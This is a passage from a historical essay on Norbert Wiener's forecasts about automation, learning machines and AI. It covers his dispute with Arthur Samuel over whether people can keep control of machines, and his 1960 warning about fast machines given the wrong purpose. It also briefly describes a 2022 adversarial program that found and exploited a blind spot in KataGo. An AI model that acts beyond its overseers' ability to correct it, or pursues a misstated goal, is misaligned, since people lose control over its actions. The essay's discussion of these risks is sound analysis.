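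Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its 14 members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the economist Robert Solow, and Daniel Bell, who had called forecasts of a jobless population silly. In its February 1966 report, the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It said that machines helped determine who lost their jobs, but that total demand for goods and services mattered far more for how many people were unemployed and for how long.

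This described the 1960s well, and the fall in unemployment that year supported it. The commission did not claim it would always hold. It saw no sharp break in technical progress and thought one unlikely in the next ten years, so it said little about machines that could do nearly any kind of work.

Its recommendations were also bolder than its conclusion. The commission wanted the government to create public service jobs, starting with 500,000, for people who could not find other work, and to consider a minimum income for every family. It also proposed two years of free education after high school. Reuther and two other union presidents on the commission still complained that the report lacked urgency. A plan for a family income floor passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate. Wiener had feared that the country would have no plan for automation, but it had several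 and dropped the most ambitious parts once unemployment fell.

### Recent agreements

Two agreements from 2025 resemble the options Wiener gave Reuther. In February, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes but must add jobs when they do. The ban is close to the suppression Wiener suggested, but it applies only to the docks and only for the length of the contract. It is feasible there because a ship bound for New York cannot easily unload somewhere with cheaper labor, whereas a car company can often build its next factory elsewhere.

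Video game performers have a contract closer to his other option. SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen and voice actors, went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and ratified an agreement a year later. A company must get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of her voice or movements, tell her how it will use the replica, and pay her for the use. She can also suspend her consent to new material during a strike. That deals with the problem the refinery workers had, since the company can't replace a striking actor with her own replica. It doesn't protect her from a synthetic voice that isn't based on a particular person.

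Resnikoff, a former UAW organizer, argues in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, an interview by Checa, that workers should not accept AI in the workplace as natural or inevitable. The dockworkers' and actors' contracts both show that a union can still set terms. But the dockworkers control a bottleneck and the actors own something the companies want to copy, and an accounts clerk has neither advantage.

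### "Human values other than buying or selling"

Wiener's most general remedy, given in *Cybernetics*, was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He thought it would take a good deal of planning and a good deal of struggle, which at best would be over ideas. He did not say who should do the planning, how people without wages would get food and housing, or which goods should stop being for sale. The remedy is an aspiration that could be accepted both by supporters of the guaranteed income proposed in "The Triple Revolution" and by people who wanted public ownership of industry.

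Wiener had a real objection to judging automation by the money it saves. If a machine does a dull job for $10,000 a year less than a worker, the owner counts a gain of $10,000. The accounts leave out the worker's loss of income, friends and standing, as well as the relief of someone who hated the job. A government that wants to count these effects needs a way to weigh them against each other, and Wiener didn't supply one.

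The letter to Reuther contains most of Wiener's policy proposals. In it he asked for the profits to go to an organization dedicated to labor, which addressed who would own the machines. Ownership matters a great deal if wages collapse while output grows. Layoff pay and retraining help people get to another job, but they are of little use if no other job pays a living wage. However, his plan would have covered only the people the organization chose to help. A car workers' union that owned a profitable computer company would have had no obligation to typists, though Wiener expected machines to replace them too.

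## Machines that learn to play games

The machines in Wiener's early forecasts about factories and offices mostly followed rules that people had written. By 1960 he was more concerned with learning machines, which change how they act after examining their past results. His best examples were programs that played checkers and chess. The result of a game is clear, and he thought a machine could learn any activity with an equally clear test of success.

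### Looking ahead and scoring

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained why a computer has no hope of playing perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, although the method would work in principle. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 possible games. A computer that checked a million games per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

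Wiener and Shannon both proposed that the machine stop searching before the end of the game and estimate how good each position is. It tries every legal move and every reply for two or three moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Wiener sketched this method in a short note in *Cybernetics* in 1948, and Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, listed the book among his references.

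In Shannon's sample scoring, each side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king's value is high enough that checkmate outweighs everything else. A side loses half a point for each badly placed pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move open to it. The position's score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead but has two more badly placed pawns and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, slightly in White's favor.

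The machine can't simply pick the move that could lead to the highest score, because the opponent will choose replies that lower it. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, even if a weaker reply to one of the others would have given White a higher score. To look further ahead, the machine works backward from the last positions it considers, taking the lowest score at each of Black's turns and the highest at each of White's.

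Looking three moves ahead for each side in chess means scoring about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at a million per second. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to drop pointless lines early and follow checks and captures further. It also had to avoid ending its search halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side briefly seems to be a queen ahead.

### Learning from won and lost games

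A machine like this makes the same mistake every time. Wiener suggested imagining a game against it by mail, without knowing the opponent was a machine. A good player would notice its rigid personality, find a trick that worked, and use it in every game. Shannon thought its chief weakness was that it "will not learn by mistakes". He suggested a second program that would change the numbers in the score according to the results of past games, but he didn't think the methods known at the time were very practical.

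Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described machines that worked in much the same way. From time to time, such a machine stops playing and reviews its record of earlier games. It looks for the weights that best fit the games it won rather than those it lost or drew, then resumes playing with the new weights.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave two sets of weights that a designer might choose for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces: 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose the machine starts with the first set and has to choose between two moves:

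| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +2 | 0 | −1 | 20 + 0 − 2 = 18 | 18 + 0 − 4 = 14 |
| Move B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 | 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 |

At first the machine plays A, which gives up a piece for command of the board. If its record shows that it tends to lose after such moves, it might switch to the second set of weights and play B. An opponent who had been winning by offering it command in return for pieces would then need another strategy.

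Wiener compared the learning chess machine to his anti-aircraft predictor, which used statistics from many earlier flights to predict the current one. The chess machine likewise uses weights to choose a move in the current game, and it sets those weights using many past games.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM had already built a learning program for checkers, mostly in his spare time, and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). In 1955 he finished the first version that could learn, and it appeared on television the following February. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president correctly predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's stock by fifteen points.

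The program looked at least three turns ahead, counting each side's move as one turn, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It usually took about 30 seconds per move. Samuel tried two ways of making it learn.

In the first, the program saved positions from its games along with their scores. If a three-turn search ended at a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-turn search, the program was in effect looking six turns ahead. With about 53,000 saved positions it played good openings and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

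The second method adjusted the weights the program used to score positions. The program scored each position on 16 factors, which it chose from 38 that Samuel had supplied, plus the advantage in pieces, whose weight Samuel fixed. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. On each turn, Alpha compared its score for the previous position with a new score it got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier score had been too low, so Alpha shifted weight toward the factors that had counted in its favor. If the new score was lower, it did the opposite. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a bad combination.

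Unlike the machine Wiener described, Samuel's program could learn during a game, whenever two of its own estimates disagreed. About 20 of the 68 moves in a typical game changed the weights. If the program had learned only from wins and losses, it would have had one result to learn from per game and no way to tell which moves were responsible.

Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games. Its play improved from extremely poor to better than average, but very unevenly. Samuel had earlier found that the weights could swing back and forth if the program compared new scores with ones it had calculated before its latest adjustment. He compared this to the instability that a long delay causes in an electrical feedback loop. Such a delay also makes a ship's rudder overshoot. After he revised the program, it learned much more steadily, and in a second series it won 18 games, drew six and lost four. He concluded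 that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote the program.

Wiener cited this result repeatedly, giving the time as 10 to 20 hours. In *God and Golem* he acknowledged that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Wiener still thought the program might begin to approach master level with some more work on the endgame.

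He was much too optimistic. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the nation's foremost players. In an account reprinted by the University of Alberta, Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger checkers program, points out that Nealey had not yet won even a state championship and that both sides made bad mistakes in the endgame. Nealey won one game of the rematch and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players in the world championship match and lost all eight. Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers in 2007 by proving that perfect play leads to a draw, but people had believed for decades that Samuel had already solved it.

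### The chess predictions

In 1948 Wiener thought a crude chess machine might play as well as most people but would almost certainly lose to a careful, proficient player. In 1954 he went further, accepting what he took to be Shannon's view that a machine looking two moves ahead would play at a high amateur level and possibly at master level. In his paper, Shannon had promised only a "tolerably good" game, but Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that Shannon thought a machine could beat everyone except the greatest masters.

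To reach master level, the programs of the next few decades had to look more than two moves ahead. In 1983 Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Shannon's old laboratory, became the first program to earn a master's rating in the United States. It examined up to 160,000 positions per second and usually looked about four moves ahead for each side, and further during exchanges. But a program with good enough scoring needs very little look-ahead. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a neural network that scores each legal move without trying out the replies, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It learned from millions of positions scored by Stockfish, a strong program that does look ahead. A master-level two-move machine was therefore possible, but nobody in 1954 could have written the scoring it needed.

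Wiener also wrote in 1954 that a chess machine that learns probably did not "lie very far in the future". A checkers program that learned appeared within a year, but chess took much longer. KnightCap's makers reported in 1998 that their chess program had adjusted its own weights while playing on the internet, rising from ordinary club strength to about master level in three days and 308 games.

Wiener gave a date for master-level chess only secondhand. In the 1960 article he wrote that some of his friends expected it in 10 to 25 years, but that he was no chess expert and would not venture such a prediction himself. That meant 1970 to 1985, or 1974 to 1989 if we count from 1964, when he repeated it in *God and Golem*. Belle falls within both periods, so his friends' forecast was good. They also expected people to lose interest in chess once machines could play like masters, but millions of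 people still play, often on phones that could beat any of them.

Wiener reported the right date but was wrong about how machines would come to play chess well. In 1961 he wrote that a learning machine could master chess only if its designers divided the learning into separate stages for the opening, middle game and endgame. Belle reached master level mainly through speed, using purpose-built chess circuits. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, used the same approach and could examine about 200 million positions per second. Its engineers set most of the scoring by hand, with help from grandmasters, and the rules let them change the program between games. Shannon had thought that a computer with a special "chess organ" would be ideal but too expensive. Deep Blue, with 480 chess chips, was much closer to Shannon's plan than to Wiener's learning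 machine.

The learning machine came twenty years later with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which side was winning and which moves were worth examining, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. DeepMind then adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the results of the games and to the moves the search had selected. AlphaZero learned both from wins and losses, as Wiener had described, and from its own look-ahead, as Samuel's program did.

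According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and lost none. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Wiener had expected a machine's chess to be stiff and rather uninteresting, but in one of the games against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up a pawn on the seventh move to get its pieces into better positions, and won on the seventieth.

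The history of Go best supports Wiener's emphasis on learning. In *God and Golem* he predicted that Go would keep challenging engineers after chess, and no program beat a top professional in an even match until 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had written successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing against themselves. AlphaZero then used the same design for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

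Wiener was partly right about how opponents affect a learning machine. He thought the best way to train a master machine was to have it play many different good players, and that badly chosen ones might more or less ruin it, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. Samuel ran into this problem. When the opponent blundered, Alpha's position suddenly improved, and the program credited whichever factors had been in its favor at the time. Samuel had to make it adjust less when its position turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse.

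AlphaZero shows that a program can learn without human opponents, since its opponent in self-play was always about as good as it was. But self-play can leave weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for them in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by self-play and was far stronger than any human. The attacking program was poor at ordinary Go, but it found a way to surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, a tactic KataGo had not faced often enough in training to defend against in time. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games.

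Wiener also doubted that a player should assume the opponent will always find the best reply. He argued that Admiral Nelson won quickly because he knew how inexperienced the enemy fleets were, and that a mongoose kills a cobra by learning the rhythm of its strikes. This is good advice for a person playing a weaker opponent, but the strongest chess programs have mostly planned for the best reply anyway, because a move that is good against the best reply usually does well against a worse one too.

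### The dispute in *Science*

In 1954 Wiener thought machines were far too crude to take control of people by themselves, but he feared that some people would use them to control others. By December 1959, when he gave the lecture that became the *Science* article, he took more seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would dominate mankind. Learning programs were a large part of the reason.

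Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine must always remain under its maker's control.

Wiener allowed that we might eventually work out why any machine did what it did. But he argued that this may take much longer than the machine takes to act, and then the understanding comes too late to prevent harm. If a car is moving too fast for the driver to react, it may hit the wall even though the brakes work. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it.

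Wiener's evidence was the checkers program, which could beat the man who wrote it after a short period of learning. He concluded that its programmer no longer had "completely effective control" of it. Its tactics could be unforeseen, and he considered even its choice of weights original. He saw no definite limit to how far machines could improve their own ways of learning. He thought the brain would still be better at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

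Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960, with the word "refutation" in its title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has the longest extract. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from them by the programmer's rules, and it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

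The quarrel also reached a wider public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes press coverage that treated Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. Samuel's employer sold computers and had an interest in reassuring people, but Samuel also knew the checkers program better than anyone, and it gave him good evidence. He had fixed the rule that having more pieces is good, because the program needed a goal. If he had reversed the sign, he wrote in 1959, the program would have learned to get better and better at giving its pieces away. He also supplied the list of 38 factors, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

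Wiener answered the objection in *God and Golem*. He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that the designer did not necessarily foresee all of its new habits, and that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating the machine.

This last step doesn't quite work. Shannon had pointed out in 1950 that even a machine that never learns might beat its designer, who could predict its moves in principle but not in the time allowed for a game. Losing to a machine at checkers is also different from losing control of it. Shannon noted in Scientific American that a designer annoyed at losing could change the program to make it play worse. Samuel could do that too, or switch the computer off. Wiener needed an example other than checkers, one in which the machine acted too fast for its owner to step in.

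A bigger gap in Samuel's reply is that it mostly refuted the idea that machines have a will, which Wiener's argument about speed and understanding does not need. Wiener invited the confusion by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. Unlike a slave, the checkers program had no wishes of its own, only the goal that Samuel gave it. But a program without wishes can still do something its maker did not expect. Creative Computing (1977) quotes an unnamed researcher who said it was "indubitably true" that computers do only what people program them to do, but that this supported none of the usual conclusions.

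AlphaZero supports Samuel's view that a machine's goal comes from the people who build it. DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules, the value of a win and the method of learning, and AlphaZero played only to win. Its moves came from the engineers only in the sense that Wiener had already granted. Nobody gave it a list of factors, the value of a queen or any openings. It learned these from its own games, and the engineers could not have written them down beforehand. AI systems have also proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so their builders can hardly have supplied the proofs.

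Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had made the opposite mistake of believing that computers would always be severely limited.

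This was a reasonable judgment on the twenty years after their dispute, since most computers in 1981 still followed rules that programmers had written out. It fits today's language models much less well. Engineers choose the examples and rewards for training such a model, but they don't write the rules it follows, and a badly stated goal can lead it to do things they never wanted. They have to test the finished model to find out how it behaves, and even then they can miss something, as KataGo's makers did.

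## Work Wiener thought machines would do badly

Wiener thought people would keep a large advantage over machines in work that, unlike checkers, has no clear rules or clear result. He put this most plainly less than a month before he died, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said a computer is extremely good at working on "well-presented data" but can't compare with a person in handling data that "haven't yet jelled".

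Wiener was happy to let computers sell tickets and keep books. Ticket sales provide well-presented data, since every sale has a date, a seat and a price. A poet's half-formed idea is much harder to present to a machine. Wiener said that computers had much less intuition than people, though he did not say that it was impossible for them. He also said that it wasn't economical to make them do things people did so much better.

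In *God and Golem*, Wiener had called the ability to handle "vague ideas, as yet imperfectly defined" the brain's chief advantage. Computers of the time could hardly program themselves to deal with such ideas. He wrote that in poems, novels and paintings, the brain works very well with material that any computer "would have to reject as formless". When the magazine's interviewer asked whether anyone was teaching machines to write, Wiener took the question to be about handwriting and described devices that turn it into code and back.

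### The size of a brain

One of Wiener's reasons was the size of the parts. He put the volume of a neuron at about a millionth of a cubic millimeter, and the smallest transistor at about one cubic millimeter. With one transistor for each neuron, a computer equivalent to a brain would fill a sphere about thirty feet across. Since nobody could pack the parts as tightly as cells fit in a brain, he thought the real machine would need a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper.

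A thirty-foot sphere has room for about 400 billion parts of one cubic millimeter each. Two of the Blackwell processors that Nvidia announced in 2024 contain slightly more transistors than that, and they fit on a desk. The comparison overstates what the chips can do, because a neuron has thousands of connections and does much more than one transistor. Even so, machines have mostly lost the disadvantage in size that Wiener described in terms of buildings.

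Wiener had relied on the same argument in a 1952 paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". At the time, he saw no danger that machines would have a will of their own, only that they would embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In his 1981 comments on the paper, Samuel wrote that Wiener was complacent about computers partly because of their "spatial inferiority" to the brain. Samuel thought Wiener had correctly picked out tasks that would be difficult for computers, but had mistaken difficult for impossible. He did not blame Wiener for failing to foresee the chips of 1981 and the prospect of a million circuit elements on a square centimeter.

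Samuel also found it curious that computers were mainly used to store and process information, which he said Wiener had thought they couldn't do. This is hard to reconcile with *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where Wiener expected computers to do much of an office's bookkeeping and filing. Samuel quotes no sentence to support his claim, so Wiener may have meant storage on the scale of human memory. If so, he was still wrong, since a cheap disk now holds more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

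### Memory made of gene-like substances

By 1964 Wiener expected computers to overcome some of their disadvantage in size by borrowing from biology. He told U.S. News & World Report that scientists had begun to suspect, within the past year or so, that the nervous system stores memories in nucleic acids, much as genes store heredity. He guessed that engineers would use such substances as computer memory in the "next decade or so", perhaps reading and writing them with light of particular wavelengths. He admitted that much of the basic research had barely started.

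Computer memory did change completely in that decade, but the new material was silicon. DNA storage took much longer. In 2012 a Harvard group led by George Church stored a book of about 53,000 words in DNA. In 2019 Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated a machine that could write and read DNA without human help. It took 21 hours to write the word "hello" and read it back. DNA packs data very tightly and can last for thousands of years, which makes it attractive for archives, but it is far too slow for a computer's working memory.

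Wiener was right, about forty years early, that nucleic acids can hold a machine's data. His biological reason has not held up, because neuroscientists now think the brain stores memories mainly by strengthening or weakening the connections between neurons.

### Translation

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, who ran science grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked Wiener whether a computer could translate. Weaver had guessed a good deal about wartime codebreaking, and he thought of a Russian article as English written in strange symbols. He would have accepted inelegant translations of scientific papers if they were intelligible.

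In his 1947 letters to Weaver, Wiener thought little of machine translation. He was afraid that "the boundaries of words in different languages are too vague" and their emotional connotations too extensive. He conceded that Basic English, a simplified English with a very small vocabulary, suggested that people could mechanize speech further than they had. But Basic English manages with few words by using words like "get" in far more senses than usual. Weaver replied that a computer could treat "get up" and "get over" as single words. A vocabulary of 2,000 words has four million two-word combinations, which he thought a modern computer could handle.

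This doesn't really answer Wiener. "Get over" means one thing with a fence and another with a divorce, and a longer word list doesn't help the machine choose between them. Weaver (1949) had a better answer in his memorandum "Translation", where he suggested looking at enough neighboring words to settle the meaning. According to History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation*, people have called this memorandum the starting point of the statistical approach.

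By the time he wrote *God and Golem*, Wiener had become more hopeful about machine translation. The United States and Russia each needed to know what the other was saying, and they had too few translators. He thought a learning machine was the most promising approach, but such a machine needs a criterion of success. The ideal criterion would be that the translation gives its readers the same impression the original gives its own. As a more practical test, he suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, and checking that someone who knows English recognizes the result as equivalent to the original.

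Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that simply copied the English would pass it. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities used much the same test to train a pair of translation programs for English and French. They prevented copying by also scoring how closely the intermediate text resembled real French.

Wiener saw no prospect of formal rules that could tell a good translation from a bad one. He wanted an expert translator to teach the machine through exercises, as a teacher does with pupils. The machine could also offer many versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. Later it might need only an occasional refresher course, but an office using it would still need a trusted linguist, who could handle considerably more text than before. He called this "the best that we can hope of mechanical translation".

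For a long time even that looked optimistic. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding largely ended. Around 1990 IBM researchers found a method that needed neither the rules nor the teacher. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French, so they had a program work out which words tend to translate which from millions of matching sentences that people had already translated.

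Google launched its statistical translator in 2006, and by 2016 it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. That would take 40 million human translators working at 2,500 words a day, so linguists can have checked only a tiny fraction of the output. Wiener had hoped for too little from machine translation, but he was right to warn that in important matters even a small chance of error could have disproportionately serious consequences. American health regulations adopted in 2024 required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts, which is more or less the role he described.

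### Medical diagnosis

Wiener thought his argument applied to diagnosis "with equal or even greater force". He thought a machine might help pick out things for the doctor to consider, but saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis alone. He expected that a medical machine with a "closed, permanent policy" would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

An early test came from MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics by following several hundred written rules. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists who did not know which recommendations came from the program rated 65% of its choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN did well with well-presented data, but a doctor had to sit at a terminal and type in answers to its questions, which is partly why hospitals never adopted it.

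In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) introduced MAI-DxO, which carries out the whole process that Wiener wanted to leave with the doctor. A panel of AI agents questions a simulated patient, orders tests, weighs their cost, and debates the diagnosis before settling on one. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for general physicians working alone with reference materials. On emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park Jeong-min's iNews24 report (2026) gives the number of journal cases as 304 and the physicians' score without reference materials as 22%.

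Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Published cases are also unusually tidy, because a doctor has already examined the patient and written down what mattered. MAI-DxO has to request the right facts, but it doesn't have to notice signs such as a patient holding her side. The result goes well beyond what Wiener expected of a machine's medical reasoning, but it doesn't show how well the system would do with information that no one has yet sorted.

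Wiener's objection to a permanent policy still makes sense. Dmytro Sizov reports for InternetUA (2026) that the study's data suggest much of the improvement comes from more powerful underlying models. A hospital that installed such a system and never updated it would soon be using one noticeably worse than others available.

### Poems and pictures

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten famous poets from a chatbot's imitations of them. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Later that year the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, though he had avoided AI pictures with obvious flaws.

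Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had expert readers compare short passages by trained writers with AI passages, both in the style of the same well-known authors. The experts strongly preferred the human passages when the researchers had only given a chatbot instructions, but preferred the AI passages when the researchers had first trained it on an author's complete works.

These tests cover imitations of a page or less, and they don't show that a machine can write a great novel. But Wiener thought a computer would have to reject such material as formless, and computers now work with it routinely.

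### How machines learned from unorganized data

Wiener knew two ways to get a machine started on a task. A person could write the rules, or supply a test of success and let the machine learn. Poems seem to have neither rules a person could write down nor a test of success. Wiener missed that a machine could get its test from the material itself, by predicting a hidden part of it.

Suppose a text contains the words "she felt a sharp pain in her chest". A language model sees everything up to "her" and gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is

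−ln p,

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. If it gave "chest" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and if it gave it 50%, the penalty is 0.7. Training changes the model's billions of weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then does the same for the next word, and so on through trillions of words. Nobody marks the nouns or explains what a chest is. But a model can't predict medical notes, sonnets and Russian newspapers well without picking up a good deal of grammar, fact and style.

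Many image generators learn in a similar way. Engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to estimate that noise, with the average squared error as the penalty. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left.

Wiener came close to the idea that a machine might learn to write by repeatedly predicting how text continues, but he apparently never considered it. His wartime predictor estimated the rest of a message from its beginning, his theory covered separating signals from noise, and he measured success by the average squared error.

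Wiener's remark that machine intuition wasn't economical was correct when he made it and for decades afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The fastest computer of 1964 could do about three million a second, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken roughly three billion years. In the same interview, Wiener expected future computers to have enough variety to do what the brain does, "waste a lot of effort and still get something", which is a fair description of how engineers train language models.

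Language models are also trained with the help of human critics, much like the linguist Wiener wanted to choose among alternative sentences. Once a model has learned to predict text, companies have people compare several of its answers to the same request, and train it to give the kind they prefer. Wiener wanted the expert involved from the beginning, but these critics start after the model has done most of its learning.

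When U.S. News & World Report asked whether machines might learn more than people, Wiener said certainly not for a long time, "if ever", because learning is easier for us. He was right that people learn more easily. A child speaks fluently after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on roughly 11 trillion. But a machine that learns thousands of times less efficiently can still end up learning more if it is trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years would get through only about 2.6 billion words.

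### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1960, Wiener described a series of levels of decision and predicted that the brain would long stay ahead of machines at some level. In chess, the lowest level is choosing a move. The levels above it are choosing a strategy, deciding which considerations should shape the strategy, and deciding how much of the past is still relevant. Machines with fixed rules worked only at the lowest level, and learning machines had started to work at the next one.

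His prediction is nearly impossible to disprove, because whenever a machine masters one level somebody can name a higher one. It does suggest a useful question, which is what part of a job is left for the person. Mathematics now gives a good example, and from a field Wiener knew. In the early 1930s his methods led to a new proof of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a large number x. Primes near t have a density of about 1/ln t, so integrating 1/ln t up to x gives an estimate, li(x). If π(x) is the true number, the Riemann hypothesis implies that

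|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

for every x above 2,657. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, and the hypothesis allows an error of about 550.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved a related result but could not resolve the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. According to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasters in November still expected a proof around 2035. About a week later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

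He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Dozens of people had compiled the proof within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

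Alpöge's account of who did what is the most interesting evidence about Wiener's limit. He thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the right situation in which to try it. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. At one point the argument needed a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long to make it, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. Wiener had reserved for the brain the ability to see that two half-formed ideas belong together, and a person did supply that step. But Claude's suggestion wasn't routine calculation. It helped that a proof, like a game of checkers, has an indisputable result.

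People still have to understand what the machine produced. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet published a written paper. At ten pages a day, reading it would take a mathematician 68 years. Wiener warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's work only long after the machine had finished it. Alpöge expects someone to simplify the proof massively, perhaps very soon, and that person will probably use Claude to do it.

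## Machines given the wrong purpose

Samuel's reply, that a machine only carries out its makers' intentions, is little comfort if the makers have stated those intentions badly. This problem was Wiener's main worry in the 1960 *Science* article, and his conclusion there has probably influenced AI researchers more than anything he wrote about factories or jobs.

### The 1960 argument

Wiener's argument starts from the idea that a machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing. Controlling a machine is a feedback process, so the operator needs information as well as a working switch. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease. The patient's muscles may be healthy, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his legs are.

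Wiener warned that an owner who can't correct a machine while it runs had better be sure the goal he gives it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not something that only looks like it. He applied this warning to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the information to step in, a condition that is easy to lose when the warning is quoted. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because someone who sets it too low feels cold and turns it up.

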